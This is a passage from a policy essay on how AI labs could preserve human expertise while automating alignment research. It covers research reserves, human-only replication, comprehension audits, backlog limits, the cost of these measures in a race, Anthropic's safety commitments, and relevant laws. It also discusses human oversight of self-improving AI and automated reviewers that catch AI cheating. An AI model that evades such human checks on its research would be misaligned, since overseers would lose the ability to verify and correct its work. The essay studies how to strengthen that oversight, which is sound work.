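The calculation assumes that people who qualify have learned what the job requires. Suppose that half of what anyone knows about current models and tools goes out of date every six months. If a two-year course teaches this material evenly, about a third of it will still be current when trainees qualify. If the course teaches it all in the last six months, about 72% will be. Trainees should therefore start with the lasting skills, perhaps at a university, and finish in a lab, learning the systems it uses at the time.

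People who have already qualified need to keep up too. Suppose they need six weeks to learn a new generation of models properly:

| A new generation arrives every | Share of their time spent catching up |
|---|---|
| Six months | 23% |
| Three months | 46% |
| Six weeks | 100% |

In the last case the reserve would never do any work, and hiring more people wouldn't help, because each new hire would have the same problem. The lab could divide the models among the reserve's members so that each has less to learn. It could also slow the turnover of models, for instance by adopting the nine-month age limit that the AI Futures Project suggested for models used in research.

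If neither is possible, the lab should narrow the reserve's duties. Members could still check statistics, rebuild small experiments and keep older systems running, but the lab shouldn't count their approval as evidence about a new model they haven't had time to study.

### Setting up a reserve

A lab could borrow from all these fields as follows.

1. Write down what the reserve must be able to do without current AI, and for how long. An example would be to keep the safeguards on released models working for three months while re-examining the evidence behind the latest release.
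2. Set a minimum of half a day a week of unaided work on live research, which for 20 people comes to about 1,100 hours a quarter. Replications would count. Anyone who misses a quarter spends a week working under a colleague before judging results again.
3. Rehearse a withdrawal once a year. Without warning, cut the reserve off from the current models for two weeks and have it continue a real safety project. Note each point at which work stops, such as a script that only an agent has ever read, and fix it.
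4. Give members time to study each new generation of models, and test them on it without AI before they judge its work.
5. Have researchers record why they made important choices, including what they tried first and which odd details must stay.
6. Put the reserve's time and budget under someone who is not responsible for releases.

The sixth step is based on what happened to the pilot plant. The NNSA had identified Fogbank as a top risk but still moved the plant's money to other programmes when they needed it. A reserve's practice time is also easy to divert, because other work needs its members' skills and nobody notices the missed practice until an emergency. Rehearsals help protect that time, because a failed one gives managers a reason to restore it before the lab needs the reserve.

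A two-week rehearsal can show that a team is able to keep things running without AI, but not that it can produce new research that way. In its review of an earlier warhead, quoted by the GAO, the NNSA warned against the attitude that "we did it before so we can do it again". A lab should apply that warning to a team that last finished a project without AI several years ago.

### Finding recruits: a warning from mathematics

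Nobody appears to publish figures on junior hiring in alignment, so outsiders can't tell whether labs are still hiring enough beginners to fill a reserve. In mathematics, where AI has recently solved famous problems, many beginners are thinking of leaving. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 people from nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

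The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* adds that only 9% of respondents thought they had become more likely to stay, while 76% thought AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track job and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

Respondents said whether their chance of staying had gone down, but not by how much, so the 70% figure doesn't show how many will leave. Someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone about to quit. Invitations spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Brandenberger and colleagues themselves warn against treating the survey as rigorous data collection. Nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated results, so opinion may have shifted since.

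The survey is still a useful warning, because a reserve depends on people who start training years before anyone needs them. Students who expect AI to do the job by the time they qualify have little reason to start. A lab or government could give them a reason by guaranteeing several years of employment after training, whatever AI can do by then.

Labs could also recruit mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, joined OpenAI's safety team and said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he was trying to direct people into AI safety. One survey respondent was considering the same move. More respondents disliked using AI for research (55%) than liked it (31%), so some might welcome a job that requires them to work without it. Mathematicians would already be used to careful reasoning but would need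 to learn experimental work. If that training took one year instead of two, the lab in the example could keep its 20 people with only three in training.

### Whether to pay people for work that AI can do

Trainees have traditionally learned by doing a field's routine work, and AI agents can now do much of that work more cheaply. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) argues that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity, meaning people who mainly run experiments that others have specified. He predicted in March that AI would almost fully automate such work within 6 to 12 months.

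He thinks the scarce skills are choosing which research directions matter and turning vague worries into precise questions, such as defining deceptive alignment exactly enough to test for it. He expects both to need people for at least 18 months. As experiments get cheaper, a researcher who chooses them well can achieve more, so he would fund people with good judgement and the tools to direct many agents.

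Later evidence mostly supports this division, since agents have handled the engineering in research projects much better than they have judged which hypotheses and proposals to pursue. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, so implementation may be taking longer to automate than Africa expected, though his forecast runs until March 2027.

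Africa does not explain how newcomers would acquire the judgement he wants to fund, but they may acquire some of it through routine work. In a survey of nearly 2,000 Americans, reported in WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* (2026), most agreed that the routine tasks given to junior staff build skills for more advanced work. One of the young mathematicians urged colleagues to give small projects to PhD students even if ChatGPT could do them. This person's first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed, and doing them led to meeting a mentor who helped throughout the PhD. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematics professor quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*, worries that students could now use AI to get publishable results without learning to solve problems.

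The evidence for this is mostly opinion and experience. The trial in which programmers learned less when AI could write their code is stronger evidence, but it tested knowledge of a software library, not research judgement. Some routine work may also teach very little, such as spending a month copying settings from one experiment to the next.

Much of the disagreement is about how long human judgement will be needed. If a funder backs 20 experienced researchers, trains nobody, and loses 15% of them a year, about 16 will remain after 18 months (the period Africa's forecast covers), nine after five years, and four after ten. If AI matches human judgement within two years, people who start training now will qualify just as the need for them ends, and Africa's advice will have saved money. If it takes much longer, or if somebody must still be able to check the AI's judgement, the funder will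 run short of the people Africa considers most valuable.

Since nobody knows which will happen, the funder should follow Africa's advice when the goal is output but make an exception for training. It would pay beginners to do implementation work so that they learn from it, and choose tasks likely to go wrong in instructive ways. Beginners could still use AI as a tutor. Mol, for example, sets his assistant to ask questions and withhold the answer so that he has to work it out himself.

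A funder that supports several groups could also test whether implementation work builds judgement. It could randomly assign half its trainees to run experiments by hand for six months and the other half to direct agents for the same period, then have both halves choose between research proposals without using AI. With 26 people in each half, as in the programmers' trial, the test would have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one found there.

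## What the measures cost, and whether a lab in a race would keep them

Preserving expertise takes staff time, and it may also delay the lab's next model. The staff time is easier to estimate. In the examples so far, people spend about 7,800 hours a quarter reading findings, 5,760 repeating results and 1,100 on unaided practice. Audits on the scale of the proposed pilot would add 150, for a total of about 14,800 hours, not counting trainees. A lab with 1,000 researchers has 520,000 working hours a quarter, so the measures would take less than 3% of them. But if 100 alignment researchers did all of this work, it would take 28% of their time.

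Researchers may think an hour of practice without AI sets their work back by much more than an hour. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. Anyone who believes this will feel that four hours of unaided practice take the place of 48 hours' worth of ordinary work. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so the true loss may be much smaller, but people who believe it still have a reason to skip the practice.

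### When a check delays the next model

A check holds up a model only if it takes longer than the time before somebody needs the answer:

$$\text{delay} = \max(0,\ \text{length of check} - \text{time until the answer is needed})$$

A lab might need the results of a four-week replication and a two-week audit within three weeks. Running them side by side would make the model one week late, and starting the audit only after the replication ends would make it three weeks late. If the lab had started both checks two weeks earlier and run them together, the model would not be late.

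Failed checks cause longer delays, because somebody has to fix the problem. If a release depends on six techniques and each has a 10% chance of failing its audit, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%, so nearly half of the lab's releases would have to wait for a fix.

Checks can also save time by catching flaws that would force the lab to retrain a model. If retraining takes 15 weeks, a check that delays every model by three weeks saves time overall when it prevents retraining for more than one model in five.

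### A lead of 26 weeks

Suppose a lab is 26 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and plans three model generations a year. Its measures add three weeks to each generation, and the rival has no such measures. The lab then loses nine weeks of its lead over a year's worth of models. If both companies produce generations twice as fast and the measures still add three weeks to each, the lab loses 18 weeks over a year's worth of models. In either case, the rival catches up at about the ninth generation.

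A faster pace is realistic, since METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, a nine-week delay loses as much progress as a 17-week delay did before. Across the interval, the equivalent delay is about 13 to 25 weeks.

This acceleration surprised some close observers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A lab that accepts a three-week check today therefore can't be sure how much progress it would give up for the same check next year.

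The example overstates the loss if the rival is partly following the leader. AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies learn from American models, by training on their outputs or stealing the models themselves, so slower American progress would slow the Chinese companies too. There is no loss if the rival adopts the same three-week checks. The loss matters most when labs are nearly level, because three weeks can then decide who releases first.

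### Carlsmith's case against relying on slow human work

The most serious objection to these measures is that they could make AI more dangerous. Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which capable AI helps build more capable AI, and another in which it helps people make such systems safe. If the first loop speeds up while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, he expects disaster unless the remaining safety problems need little work or companies hold back capabilities.

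Suppose 50 alignment researchers must complete 100 researcher-years of work before their company can safely build a certain model. If the model is four years away, they will finish with two years to spare. If AI makes capabilities research four times as fast, the model arrives after one year, when they have done half the work. AI agents that doubled the researchers' output would let them finish just in time.

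A lab that banned AI from alignment research would leave 50 researcher-years undone, but the measures considered here are much milder than a ban. If they took a tenth of the researchers' time, the team would complete 90 researcher-years instead of 100. Assume also that a fifth of the work is wrong and that the measures expose half of the errors:

| | Work completed | Sound work | Wrong work the lab still relies on |
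|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| AI without the measures | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| AI with the measures | 90 | 72 | 9 |

These figures are based on the assumption that people working without AI make errors just as often and catch none of them. With the measures, the lab produces 8 fewer researcher-years of sound work and 11 fewer of wrong work. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong result is than a missing one.

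In Carlsmith's preferred plan, AI does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, but people can still evaluate it and step in when they find a problem. He worries a little that handing work to AI will weaken human understanding and control, but thinks the safety benefits are likely to be worth it if the AI systems behave broadly as intended. But people need their own expertise to tell whether the systems are behaving that way.

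Carlsmith's argument applies most strongly to a backlog limit that covers only alignment findings, because that slows safety research without slowing capabilities research. It applies less strongly to a small reserve or a few replications. A lab can address much of it by applying comprehension gates and backlog limits to capabilities research too. Bodkin and colleagues already intend audits to cover all of a lab's research and development. Carlsmith says that holding back capabilities remains extremely important even if alignment research can be automated.

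### Delaying a sound technique or adopting a faulty one

A lab that holds a protective technique back for checking leaves its models without that protection for a while. A lab that adopts the technique at once may be relying on something that does not work. Let $p$ be the chance that the technique is faulty, $d$ the chance that the check exposes a fault, $H$ the harm a faulty technique would do, $t$ the length of the delay in weeks, and $b$ the weekly benefit of a sound technique. Waiting is better when

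$$p\,d\,H > (1-p)\,t\,b$$

For example, a sound technique might cut the chance of a serious incident by 0.3 percentage points a week, and a faulty one might raise it by the same amount because the lab has relaxed its other safeguards. One technique in ten might be faulty, and checking a technique might take three weeks and expose 70% of faults.

| If a fault would stay hidden for | Risk avoided by checking | Risk added by the delay |
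|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.08 points | 0.81 points |
| 40 weeks | 0.84 points | 0.81 points |
| 100 weeks | 2.10 points | 0.81 points |

The lab should adopt the technique immediately if a fault would show within a month, but should check it first if a fault could stay hidden for two years. If a fault would take 40 weeks to show, the two options are nearly equal, and the better one depends on how likely a fault is. If one technique in five were faulty, checking would avoid 1.68 points of risk and add only 0.72.

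No lab has published these quantities for its alignment techniques, but a lab could estimate two of them. Replicating a random sample of results would give a rough idea of how many are faulty. Reviewing past defects would show how long the known ones lasted.

If the lab holds back the new model along with the technique during the wait, nobody uses an unprotected model, but the lab loses part of its lead. The case for checking first is stronger for a new training method than for an extra monitor, because a training method changes the model itself and the lab may have to retrain to undo it. People can switch on an extra monitor straight away and study it while it runs, as long as they keep the old safeguards.

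### Those who would let AI do all of it

Some researchers and companies would go further than Carlsmith. Bodkin and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (*Nature*, 2026), which describes an agenda for automating AI research with no human inspection. They also cite Recursive, a start-up that embraces self-improving AI and uses automated reviewers to catch cheating. Both the paper and the start-up acknowledge that making such research safe is an unsolved problem.

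Practice at the frontier labs is moving in the same direction. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a series of steps for how organisations adopt AI, and put Anthropic at step 3 "and pushing toward 4". At step 3, automated reviewers check the work and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step includes any check on what people understand.

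The case for full automation is strongest where AI already does better than people, as it did in devising methods for well-measured alignment failures. If human reviewers catch little that AI reviewers miss, they are wasting their time, and the delay may do harm. Carlsmith accepts part of this argument. He thinks building a superintelligence safely will require deep understanding, but he doesn't think people must be the ones who have it by then.

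Bodkin and colleagues reply that people should have to approve and assist any self-improvement by AI until someone makes a strong, evidence-based case that it is safe without them. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove people, which is reasonable while they themselves call safety unsolved. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, though the sample is too small to show what the field thinks.

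If many trials with planted flaws showed that people added nothing to AI review, a lab could stop using people to look for those kinds of flaws. The trials would not show whether people help find kinds of flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

### What Anthropic has done under pressure

Anthropic's record is a useful guide to whether labs keep costly commitments, because it has made more of them than most labs. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It explained in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing model risks, that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

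This argument is serious and has the same form as Carlsmith's. But it would also justify dropping any safety measure that slows a lab down and that its rivals do without. In the example of the 26-week lead, managers could repeat the argument with every generation, and it would sound more convincing as the rival came closer.

Anthropic's policy still sets thresholds, and the company reports on whether its models have reached them. In a May 2026 review, METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey that the report partly relied on. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but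 found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days after METR published this review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The evidence was uncertain, and the company may have judged in good faith each time, but a lab that decides for itself whether it has met a threshold can easily decide later than an outsider would. The same would be true of a lab judging whether its own researchers understood enough.

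Criticism grew in November. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February change, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show how widely people share this view but add no evidence about what happens inside the company.

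Amodei defended Anthropic's record in his November essay, though not necessarily in reply to the statement. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it does not. He adds that a company could set a good example just as well from second place.

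Anthropic's recent delay to its next model is at least as long as two generations of checks would take in the example. So a company under pressure may slow down when it sees a reason to, yet refuse to promise in advance that it will. Deciding case by case is a poor basis for measures such as a research reserve, which lose their value if the lab keeps them up only in years when it is under little pressure.

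### Four ways to make a measure hold

A lab can quickly adopt or drop a voluntary policy. Such a policy works best when breaking it would embarrass the lab, which requires outsiders to know the rule and whether the lab is following it. Outsiders could easily check a promise to complete 12 replications a quarter and publish the number, but would find it nearly impossible to tell whether a lab had broken a promise to "maintain human expertise".

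Outside evaluators can do the checking. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing access like an employee's. They are to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training processes and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan (2026) describes the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither commitment includes testing what researchers understand, though Bodkin and colleagues think audits would fit naturally into such a programme.

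METR's study of Anthropic, which was separate from this commitment, shows what access can and cannot achieve. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work but accepts model access and usage credits from the companies. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, so most of the key evidence is missing from the report, but METR kept the right to say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

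Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That reason would apply much less to measures that protect expertise. An evaluator could publish how many teams failed an audit, or how many hours the reserve practised, without helping a rival train a better model.

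An agreement among labs would address the race directly. If the rival in the example also added three weeks to each generation, the lead would stay at 26 weeks. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, but he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. The Indian Express reports that he expects this to work better with permanent evaluators because they can verify what each company does. The agreement would also have to cover research inside the labs. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

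A law could bind every lab in a country, including those that would never sign an agreement, but it takes longer to pass and to change. Enforcing it may not always require a large inspectorate. AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties were harsh enough, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might suffice to verify how companies use their computing power. The same method could help verify human understanding, since team members usually know whether any of them has read the code.

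### What current laws require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues observe that it does not specify how much these people must understand. The article covers people who oversee systems in use, in areas such as hiring, education and policing, but not people who research how to build them. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

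Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. Such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR's *Frontier AI safety regulations* summarises the three laws for lab staff, along with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

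None of these state laws requires a lab to test what its researchers understand, but California's SB 53 could help enforce a promise to do so. It requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, and to publish their reasons within 30 days if they change it materially. A lab that wrote comprehension audits into its framework would therefore have to carry them out or explain publicly why it had stopped. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier lab, so the publicity would probably matter more.

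Amodei now wants binding federal rules that would have qualified third parties test powerful models for four kinds of danger and let the government block or deter the models' deployment. One of the four dangers is automated research that could accelerate the other three. This would be a much stronger law, but the third parties would still test only the models, not the people responsible for them.

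Other industries have legal duties of this kind. Drug manufacturers in the EU must have a qualified person who certifies each batch, and executives of American public companies must certify their financial statements. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme in AI that requires a lab to show that the responsible people understand their work before that work may continue. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but audits for the standard check whether management processes exist, not what staff understand.

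### Ranking the measures

The table lists the measures from cheapest to most expensive for the lab, using the figures from the earlier examples.

| Measure | Cost to the lab each quarter | Likely delay | How a lab could weaken it unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension gate with outside audits | 150 hours with auditors, plus time to learn the techniques | Little if teams pass, possibly weeks if one fails | Limit what auditors see or whom they can question |
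| Research reserve | 1,100 hours of practice, 390 of teaching, and six trainees | None in normal times | Cancel practice, or stop taking trainees |
| Human-only replication | 5,760 hours | None if it starts early enough | Pick easy results, or let people use AI quietly |
| Backlog limit | 7,800 hours of reading, and half of the agents' findings | Often, if the next model needs findings that are waiting | Call important findings minor, or read faster |

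The ranking depends on the size of each programme. A lab that did three replications a quarter would spend 1,440 hours on them, fewer than it would spend on the reserve. The lab loses the most from the backlog limit, even if the reviewers would have spent the same hours reading anyway, because it gives up 1,950 findings a quarter.

Outside audits are also the hardest measure to weaken without anyone noticing. An outsider chooses the project, asks the questions and records the grade, and a missed meeting leaves evidence. Replication is the next hardest, if outsiders choose at least some of the results to be replicated. They can count the completed replications and read the code, but they would struggle to prove that nobody asked an AI for help.

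The reserve is third. An evaluator can check its size, hours and rehearsals in a few days, but without that check a lab could neglect it for years before anything went wrong. The backlog limit is the easiest to weaken. It depends on thousands of small decisions about which findings are important and how carefully to read them, and a lab under pressure could lower its standards for all of them while reporting the same backlog.

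This ranking assumes that outsiders run the audits. If the lab examined its own teams, the gate would drop from first place to near the bottom, because a manager could raise the pass rate by arranging easier questions.
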